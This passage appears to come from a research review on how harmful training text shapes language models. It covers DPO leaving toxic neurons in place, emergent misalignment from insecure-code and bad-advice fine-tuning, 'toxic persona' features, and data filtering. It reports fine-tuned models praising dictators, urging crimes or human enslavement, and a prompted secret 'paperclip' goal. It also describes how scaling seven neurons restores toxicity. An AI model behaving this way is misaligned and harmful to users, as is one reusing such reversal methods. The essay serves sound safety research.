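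*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with real Twitter posts, which were trivial rather than hateful. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on either short, popular tweets or an equal amount of long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, then applied the same instruction tuning. On a questionnaire scale from 0 to 100, the model's psychopathy score rose from 2 to 76 after the popular tweets, but it also rose to 40 after the long tweets, which were meant to be the healthy comparison. About half of the increase after the popular tweets was therefore not due to their popularity or brevity.

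*Social Priors* also tested whether bad text about AIs has the same effect as bad text about people. When the researchers trained Qwen on the misaligned-AI documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, it accepted only 7.8% of the claims that people mainly use AI to exploit others. One such model in a group of five still ruined the lake in 10 of 15 runs, but it hardly ever planned to deceive the others, while the antisocial model planned to deceive them in every run. Results for text about AI are therefore a poor estimate of what models learn from hate speech or scam guides.

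Baines and colleagues came closest to removing the influence of earlier text by inventing a world, described in no corpus, where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

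These nearly equal results support the view that neither kind of motive is inherently easier to teach. But the invented world did not remove every earlier influence, because the models had certainly read about saving money. Profit-seeking is also much milder than cruelty or deceit.

The charter motive was less durable than the profit motive. When the researchers changed 2% of the practice examples to favour the opposite motive, the charter models' rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, while the profit models' rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. The charter is harder to apply, since a clerk has to check skills, workloads and several tie-breaking rules, while maximising profit only requires finding the cheapest crews. Good conduct may be easier to dislodge when it is more complicated than the bad alternative. After the change, the charter models could still recite the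 rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before.

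## What fine-tuning and models' internals show about harmful text learned earlier

Harmless fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests again, which suggests that post-training suppresses the patterns learned from harmful text without removing them. Researchers can check this more directly by looking inside the model.

### Bypassing toxic patterns without erasing them

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO shows the model pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely. Each pair contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of a Wikipedia sentence.

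Each layer of the model contains 4,096 neurons, and their combined output is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i=\sigma(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations that reaches the neurons. The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the activations when it is active. Some of these additions make particular kinds of words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 comments labelled as toxic or harmless, then looked for the neurons whose $v_i$ was closest in direction to the probe. One of these neurons made swearwords more likely, and another did the same for words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

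Preference fine-tuning lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extreme toxicity. Yet it barely changed the model's weights, including those of the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes elsewhere shifted $x$ so that it activated these neurons less. The neurons could still produce toxic output. When the researchers multiplied $k_i$ by ten for just seven of them, the toxicity score returned to 0.458 and the model wrote as fluently as before.

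A later study by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), corrected part of this explanation. The researchers took four models from before preference fine-tuning and set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity after it. This produced 24% of the full reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium and 17% in Mistral 7B, but only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons, including some that promote the opposite of toxic language.

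The correction is about how the bypass works. The weights also barely changed in the other three models, which fits the view that preference fine-tuning erases little. But Lee and colleagues tested the reversal only on GPT-2 medium, and DPO is designed to discourage large changes. Heavier post-training could alter a model more deeply.

### A narrow bad habit that spreads

Patterns that post-training leaves in place are a greater concern if later training can accidentally bring them back. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that this may happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests paired with answers that contained hidden security flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans when asked about subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

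In these experiments, another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The better-known 20% is therefore a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves in general.

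Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course. That model showed little of the broad misalignment, which suggests that the misalignment came less from the flaws themselves than from examples of an assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

The basic effect has also appeared in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers.

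The security-course result is less certain. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the two versions of the code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the ordinary version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational one. The first training step favoured misaligned answers slightly more with the ordinary version, but this difference did not show in the model's behaviour.

Good pretraining data did not prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned four of its models on three narrow sets of bad examples, and every model became broadly misaligned. This included the model trained without text about AI and the one trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs, although both had made fewer harmful choices before the fine-tuning. A corpus with text about AI filtered out still contains plenty of text about human villains.

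Emergent misalignment can also arise when a model learns to cheat at tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which standard safety training made such a model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks. Training on pretraining-style documents that broke the association between cheating and other bad behaviour removed the problem.

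### The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

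Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score, with no bad answers to imitate, and still became broadly misaligned. They infer that the training may draw on something already present in the model. In its private reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy".

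To find the cause in GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in activation space. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for part of the pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features, and then narrowed these down:

- They compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad fine-tuning, on 44 test prompts, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.
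- They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features is called "toxic persona". In WebText, the GPT-2 corpus, the passages that activated it most strongly were largely toxic speech by morally dubious characters. In a collection of chats, it responded strongly to users who told a model to adopt a persona that ignores the model's rules. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

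Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was also more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though those models still scored 0% for misalignment. A developer might therefore notice a problem in a model's features before it appears in the model's behaviour.

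Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the four open models they studied. Turning up one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never had such an effect.

### How quickly the damage can be repaired

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice for the same number of steps left 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

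Quick realignment may be partly an artefact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating stretches of bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even when the bad advice returned. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the quick realignment disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They did not test GPT-4o, so their result is a reason to check OpenAI's finding but does not refute it.

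### From web villains to a misaligned assistant

Vetter and colleagues looked for web text that might have produced these features. They scored a million documents from Dolma 3, spread evenly over 24 topics, by how strongly each activated 23 features that can cause misalignment. The highest-scoring documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. Features related to sarcasm responded to mocking blogs and opinion posts on many subjects. A toxicity filter would miss much of this text, and some of it describes harm from the victim's side.

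The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Dolma 3 is only a stand-in. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it. For example, a detective novel may activate a model's representation of murder even if the model learned about murder from other text.

Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three of the models on the highest-scoring documents, presented as an assistant's answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and in that case nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on these raised its misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Training on questions and answers inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

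The harmful subject matter evidently contributed, but it had a clear effect only when written as an assistant's replies. This may be because web pages don't closely resemble an assistant's answers, or because text written by a language model has some other property that matters. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a model learns the harmful character in pretraining and that fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant. If so, a web page about a villain can teach a model to portray one without making its assistant behave like one.

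### The case for characters

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model explains emergent misalignment in much the same way. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Bayes' rule shows how such evidence could add up. For a malicious and an honest character,

$$\frac{p(\text{malicious}\mid\text{code})}{p(\text{honest}\mid\text{code})}=\frac{p(\text{code}\mid\text{malicious})}{p(\text{code}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{p(\text{malicious})}{p(\text{honest})}$$

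Suppose the model starts with a 0.1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer slips in a security flaw half the time, and an honest one does so 1% of the time. One flawed answer raises the probability to 4.8%, two to 71% and three to 99%. Real training changes a model much more gradually, but it also uses thousands of examples. If the user asked for flawed code for a security course, both programmers would supply it, and the probability would stay at 0.1%.

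The account also applies to harmless cases. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Someone who used the old names would most likely be from that period.

In another of their examples, the researchers wrote the first sentence of private reasoning for Claude Opus 4, which normally behaves well. The sentence was about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this answer. The model evidently retained the story from earlier training. But because the opening sentence presupposed a secret goal, the answer is weak evidence that the assistant had one.

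Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the bad fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations between the two readings gave a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a bad fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

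This is good evidence that the bad fine-tuning used an existing structure. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so there may have been no habit to generalize. Nadaf also studied only one model, which had already been through post-training, so it is unclear whether the structure came from web text.

### Critics of the character account

In the most detailed criticism, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar to the fine-tuning data. They measured the distance between the original model's activations for each of 822 test prompts and its average activations for the bad examples. Prompts closer to the examples drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

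They then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models only told to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, distance predicted harmful answers well for the fine-tuned models (−0.75) but hardly at all on average for the others (−0.08). If fine-tuning had switched the model to a generally evil character, the two groups should have shown more similar patterns.

Format also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. In Olmo 3.1, the directions associated with misalignment were similar after fine-tuning on bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice even raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

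These results are strong evidence against a single evil persona that explains every case, but weaker evidence against an account with many personas. Wang and colleagues had already found that different bad datasets activate different mixtures of features, and that insecure code produces the most distinctive mixture. Distance is also better at predicting which prompts will draw harmful answers than at explaining the content of those answers. It doesn't obviously explain why a model trained on bad car advice would recommend robbing a bank, which a reckless or mocking persona might well do.

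Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In *persona selection model*, a shorter post about the essay, Anthropic asks whether post-training might also give a model goals that belong to none of its characters. It expects that longer post-training could make AI systems less like characters, and notes that developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise more broadly the research that describes misalignment in human terms, including work on emergent misalignment. They think vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests have led researchers to read too much into models' behaviour.

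### Further training on junk tweets

Most experiments on emergent misalignment use answers written by language models, but Xing and colleagues used real posts from a collection of a million tweets. They first defined junk by engagement, as tweets with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and compared these with control tweets that had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. They also defined junk by quality, using GPT-4o-mini to pick out tweets with superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style. Its labels matched those of human judges 76% of the time.

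The researchers trained four assistants on these tweets, and for Llama 3 8B they also varied the share of junk. The engagement datasets had about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining data. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is a risk score for how the model handles harmful requests.

| Share of junk tweets (engagement definition) | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness | Risk on harmful requests |
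|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 2.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 75.6 | 61.4 |
| 0% (control tweets only) | 39.7 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 75.3 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 39.3 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 29.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 68.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 74.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 66.8 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 75.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88.8 |

Agreeableness falls steadily as the share of junk rises, but psychopathy dips at 50% junk and then rises sharply. Narcissism exceeds its original level only when all the tweets are junk. Under the quality definition, the psychopathy score is 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% and 46.1 with 100%. These erratic scores are weak evidence of a lasting change in character.

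The increased risk on harmful requests seems to come mainly from short text. When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by length alone, the junk model's risk score was 28.6 points higher than the control model's. When they selected by popularity alone, the gap was 6.4 points. The tweets' form may have weakened the model's safety training more than any bad values they expressed.

The researchers tried to reverse the damage with up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately with clean web text. Instruction tuning helped more, but even the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the original on science questions, 9 points below it on tests with long documents and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. The main repair results do not cover personality, so it is unclear whether the psychopathy score would have come down.

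### Tracing toxic output to training text

Finding text that activates a feature does not show which text taught the model to be toxic. The direct test would be to remove each document and retrain the model, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result instead. The influence of a training document $x$ on the probability that a model continues prompt $p$ with completion $c$ is

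$$I(x)=-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c\mid p)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

The term $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x)$ approximates how the model's parameters would change if document $x$ counted slightly more in training. $H$ describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves around the current parameters, and so how much the other documents limit this change. The remaining term measures how the change affects the completion's likelihood. A large positive result means giving the document more weight would make the completion more likely.

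In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried this method in its usual form. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, scored each document by its average influence on a large set of toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by only a third and made the model's perplexity 21% worse.

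The scores were misleading partly because common words and punctuation also make toxic completions more likely. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each document's influence on harmless completions. They also scored individual tokens, so that a long article would not be flagged for one insult, and gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens. They selected at most 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the toxic ones. During training, they penalised the model for predicting these tokens correctly.

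The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than ordinary ones and up to three times less toxic than models treated with methods such as DPO. The scores from a small model also worked for a model 7.5 times its size, so the method needs much less compute. But the penalty teaches the model to avoid certain words, which goes further than removing text. The experiment therefore cannot show how toxic a model would be if it had never seen those words.

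Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, estimated how much whole datasets influence a model's toxic, biased and untruthful output. They trained the model to get worse at predicting one dataset and measured how that output changed. Their estimates were more accurate than those from earlier methods, but the method cannot isolate the effect of a single insult within a document.

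Coalson and colleagues also examined their models' internals and found none of the toxic directions that remain after ordinary preference fine-tuning. Their models were also harder to provoke with adversarial prompts. This suggests that intervening during pretraining can prevent patterns that later training only bypasses. The evidence covers only models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and toxicity as defined by one classifier, Detoxify, which both chose the toxic examples and scored the results. Several of the filtering experiments also used a single classifier for both tasks.
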